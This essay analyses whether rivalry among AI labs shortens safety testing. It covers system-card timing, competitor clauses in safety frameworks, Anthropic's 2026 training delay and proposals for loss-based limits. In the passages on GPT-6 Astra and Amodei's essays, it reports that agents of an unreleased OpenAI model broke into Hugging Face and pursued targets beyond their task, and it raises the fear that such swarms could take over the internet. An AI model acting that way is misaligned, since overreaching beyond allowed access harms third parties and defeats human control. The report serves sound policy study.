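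Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Suppose a full evaluation takes 40 days for tests that a computer can run and score, and 20 days for work by human specialists. If automation makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 60 days to 24 with nothing lost. To finish in a week, the lab would have to drop most of the specialists' work or hire many more specialists to work in parallel. The tests for weapons risks need custom data and outside experts, so they are among the hardest to shorten.

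The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, however. OpenAI had shown o3's results in December 2024, almost four months before its release, so testers could have had days with the last version and much longer with earlier ones. The earlier testing is less informative if the model changed a lot in between, and OpenAI and its critics disagreed about how much it did.

Haste at OpenAI also began before R1. Trout cites a Washington Post report from July 2024, when the best Chinese model was much further behind, in which employees said that the company had failed the first test of its promise to make AI safe. The narrowing gap with China therefore can't have started the haste, though it could have made it worse.

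### What system cards and testers add

The test results in a system card are most useful on the day of release, when customers and officials can still act on them. Several cards were late or missing in early 2025. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

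A card may be late only because staff were slow to write it. If the lab had already finished its tests, the delay would reduce transparency but not safety. However, Trout also cites reports of companies running dangerous-capability evaluations only after release, too late for a bad result to prevent the release.

The record looks better in 2026, at least for the leading American labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, the day the model was released, and describes the evaluations as done before deployment. The card for Fable 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI published a card for the preview of GPT-5.6 and said it was releasing the model in phases because its benchmarks could not capture every way people might use it. The government had also asked for limits. If competition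 were steadily reducing disclosure, such cards should have become rarer during 2026.

Length and punctuality still don't show how long anyone had to test. mtslive writes that testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before its limited release in late June. If so, they received it around the time GPT-5.5 came out, and two months would be a large improvement on "days". But mtslive doesn't say who the testers were, and they may have included customers like those who tried GPT-5.2.

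GPT-6 Astra may be evidence of the opposite. According to the tracker, OpenAI resumed training on 28 August and released the model on 3 September. If the released version includes that last training, nobody can have tested the final version for more than six days. Testers may have had months with earlier checkpoints, and the pause would have been a good time to examine one. So it could be accurate to describe the model as tested for months or for days, depending on whether testing of earlier checkpoints counts.

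### Other reasons to hurry

Kahn and colleagues' account of OpenAI's code red is mostly about customers. Visits to ChatGPT fell in November 2025 while Google's Gemini gained users quickly. An investor in Anthropic estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped to 27%, compared with Anthropic's 40%, but OpenAI disputed those figures. A former OpenAI researcher said that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would "basically" kill OpenAI's sales to developers.

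The capability gap mattered to OpenAI because it threatened revenue. Altman reportedly compares competitors to a pandemic that a company must fight early, and has said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." A company with that attitude would react to a rival with a better app or a lower price even if their models were equally capable.

Investors add to the pressure. Trout points out that many AI companies lose money quickly and need growth to keep their backers, so falling behind looks like a more immediate threat to their survival than a rare catastrophe. Rivalry and investor pressure are hard to separate because investors judge a company partly by its rank. But the code red shows that OpenAI would give up some income to protect its position, since advertising and shopping were supposed to help it break even by 2030.

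AI is also speeding up model development. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. If AI helps a lab build a model in two months instead of three, the lab can release it a month sooner and still test it for just as long. Companies also release smaller updates than they used to, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation.

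Labs might release sooner because of rivalry, investor pressure or faster development, and each cause should produce a different pattern. If rivalry is the cause, labs should bring launches forward after rivals' releases, and more so when the rival has nearly caught up. If investor pressure is the cause, labs should hurry releases before funding rounds and share listings, whatever rivals do. If faster development is the cause, models should take less time to build, but testing time should not change.

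### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a lab's internal launch calendar, with each planned date, every later change and the reason for it. Suppose that ten launches that followed a strong rival release came an average of 12 days earlier than planned, and the lab's ten other launches came an average of three days late. The 15-day difference would be a fair first estimate of the effect of rivals if the two groups of models were similar and the lab had set its planned dates before the rivals' releases.

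A lab can release a model earlier without doing less safety work. If it moves a finished model's launch from 20 December to 11 December, it may lose only nine days of marketing. To find out whether it tested less, researchers would have to compare the release schedule with the test plan and check which tests the lab had scheduled, which it completed before release, and which it shortened or dropped.

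Labs are unlikely to publish their internal schedules, but they could include four facts in every system card without revealing much to competitors: the date they finalized the model, the date outside testers received that version, how much it differed from any earlier version those testers had examined, and which planned tests were not finished. With those facts for a few dozen models, outsiders could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival's models get close in capability.

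## What labs' safety commitments say about rivals

Some labs have stated in advance when a rival's behaviour would let them lower their own safety requirements. They do this in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which tests and safeguards a dangerous capability requires.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a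 Critical one.

When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it said that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

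At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. So the executives who have to worry about losing customers to a rival also decide whether that rival's safeguards are bad enough to justify weakening OpenAI's own.

OpenAI can invoke the clause only if a rival releases something dangerous, not just because the rival scores well on benchmarks. The capability gap affects how soon such a release might happen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so one that reached High would arguably meet the condition on release. UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag holds, OpenAI could have grounds to invoke the clause within months of each dangerous advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be a candidate, since it matched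 Anthropic's Mythos 5 in UK AISI's December tests, but OpenAI would have to decide that the Kimi model reached High.

OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so using the clause should leave a public record. With GPT-6 Astra, it tightened its safeguards instead. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest frontier run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing needs, so a 100-day training run takes about 120 days on the same chips. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and required stronger safeguards.

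OpenAI tightened its rules in the same month that Z.ai released GLM-5.3, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so a strong rival with weaker safeguards did not stop it. The framework's clause on rivals may change, because OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

### For and against matching a careless rival

The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. Suppose a criminal group has a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack without AI and a 10% chance with an unguarded model. If OpenAI has the only capable model, good safeguards keep the risk near 1%. If a rival has already released a similar model without safeguards, the group can use that one, and the risk stays near 10% whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI's safeguards would still cost money and turn away some legitimate users.

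But the example assumes the two models are equally useful to an attacker. If OpenAI's model is five months ahead, removing its safeguards might raise the risk from 10% to 15%. The case for relaxing safeguards therefore gets stronger as the follower catches up.

The main objection is that the least careful lab sets the standard for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still ties OpenAI's standard to the rival's. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and the rival at three, OpenAI could drop to four. If the rival then fell to one, OpenAI could drop to two.

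The condition about overall risk should block large cuts like these, but it is less effective against a series of small ones, because OpenAI would judge each adjustment separately. Ten adjustments that each added half a percentage point of risk would add five points, even if none seemed meaningful on its own.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can't make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous. The rival can affect which safeguards a High model needs, but not whether the model counts as High. Meta's February 2025 framework lacked this protection because its test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Meta's model no longer meets that test once a rival's model offers the same help.

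Google DeepMind's framework of the same month was more openly conditional. The company said that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it could apply if rivals have not adopted such measures, even if none of them has released a dangerous model.

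### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also come to depend more on what rivals do. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

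In the February 2026 revision of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop training whenever safeguards were not ready. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its promise to delay dangerous development applied mainly when it had a significant lead.

This is close to the rule in the simplest race models, where a leader uses its lead to take precautions. It has the same weakness, because if a rival catches up, the reason to delay disappears just when two labs are building equally dangerous models. And since Anthropic judges its own lead, mistakenly believing that rivals had caught up could release it from the promise just as actually losing the lead would.

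### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for restraint even though rivals were close. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

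The essay proposed three steps:

- Labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

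On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also begun to slow some of its work without waiting for an agreement.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Initial training of the next generation, from November to January | Other research, including smaller experiments |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Sales of existing models |
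| Research wait | Use of each new frontier model to improve future models, for 14 days after training | Research with older models |

The training delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Anthropic had not yet begun that model's main training. The release pause is a separate decision. If it began after Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei announced it.

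Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.

### How Amodei describes the lead

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lower end of that range is close to the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measured earlier in the year. By Amodei's figures, if the six-week pause delayed releases by the full six weeks, it would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic could lose more ground to OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly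 level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer on China as saying that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, and that America has other ways to hold China back. Anthropic had sounded more worried four months earlier, when, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, it urged tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants export controls to protect a lead that gives it time to work on safety. But the company has still used the gap to argue both for urgent action on exports and for patience in development.

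Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

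The two sides disagree more about how much time safety work needs than about the size of the lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months is valuable if another year of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but even twice that lead would be too short if the research will take a decade.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would push back the arrival of later capabilities. Lifland reports a median of only two to three days for the six-week training delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The model gives larger effects for waiting periods before a lab uses a new model in its own research:

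| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of simulated outcomes. The 14-day estimate assumes that the lab keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is rapidly accelerating research. Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait. The estimate for it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

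The training delay has such a small effect because research continues while the main run waits. Staff can keep improving the training method, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. In a simple calculation, if half of the usual progress continued during the six-week wait, the delay would set progress back by three weeks. For the setback to be only two to three days, about 94% of the usual progress would have to continue. The actual model is more complicated, but this calculation shows roughly how little the group thinks one delayed run matters.

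A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches a decisive level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Lifland is more favorable and calls the wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one.

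Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The two-to-three-day estimate does not measure how much the delay improves safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, the model will be better protected from the start of training, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the estimate undermines any claim that one delayed training run gives society much more time to prepare.

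### Stated policy or costly conduct?

The delay is evidence of what Anthropic does as well as what it promises, because the company gave something up while OpenAI was level with it. Anthropic did not start training in November, so a close rival does not always make a lab hurry. It also seems to have gone further than its February promise, which applied mainly when it had a significant lead. Competition may still have put pressure on the company, which might have waited longer if OpenAI had been a year behind.

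One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished training one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the delay would barely slow its work. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public false claim. The embedded evaluators could also check, if Anthropic let them see the training schedule from before the decision and publish what they found.

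Anthropic's need for precautions was also growing. Weeks earlier, it had said that its AI met the company's own threshold for dramatically speeding up research. The delay may therefore be better evidence of how a lab acts when it becomes more worried about its own models than of how it responds to a change in the capability gap.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for delaying training. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly because the same essay called for laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors, but it counts against the idea that shareholders must always prefer speed.

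Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the same post, gives a reason why Anthropic might slow down but refuse to stop. If its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well when they build it quickly and a 60% chance when someone else builds it, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely. A short delay could still be worthwhile under the same assumptions. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of building it first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Suppose a delay reduces its chance of being first to 40% but raises its chance of building AI safely to 85%. The overall chance is still 70%, so any larger gain in safety would make the delay worthwhile.

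Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy creates some of the competition it faces. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful lab shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to win staff and customers. He admits that being in front makes the strategy work better but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that is a poor trade if the safety standards at the top are still far too low.

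Rivalry also limits what the public can learn about these risks. METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them. This loss of transparency is a documented effect of competition, though it might also have occurred with a wider gap between labs.

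### How rivals responded

OpenAI had taken up part of the September plan before Amodei's second essay. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This was the first step Amodei had asked every lab to take. OpenAI's decision fits his idea that good practices spread, but he notes that a White House accord had urged similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

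Six days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published data that labs usually keep secret. He acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. In that passage, he linked to Amodei's first essay.

The data track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For each token, researchers record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

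loss = −(sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) / (number of tokens)

A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%, since e^(−0.7) is roughly 0.5. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

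Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Kaplan still values loss as a research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

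Losses are also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two equally good models assign the same page log probabilities that add up to −91, a lab that splits the page into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, while a lab that splits it into 100 has a loss of 0.91. The first lab would seem to have reached the limit and the second to have plenty of room. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but both labs would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's comes from its own code.

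The labs may not have long to agree on the details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the earlier rate, a lab would have taken eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the current rate it would take less than seven weeks, about as long as Anthropic's training delay.
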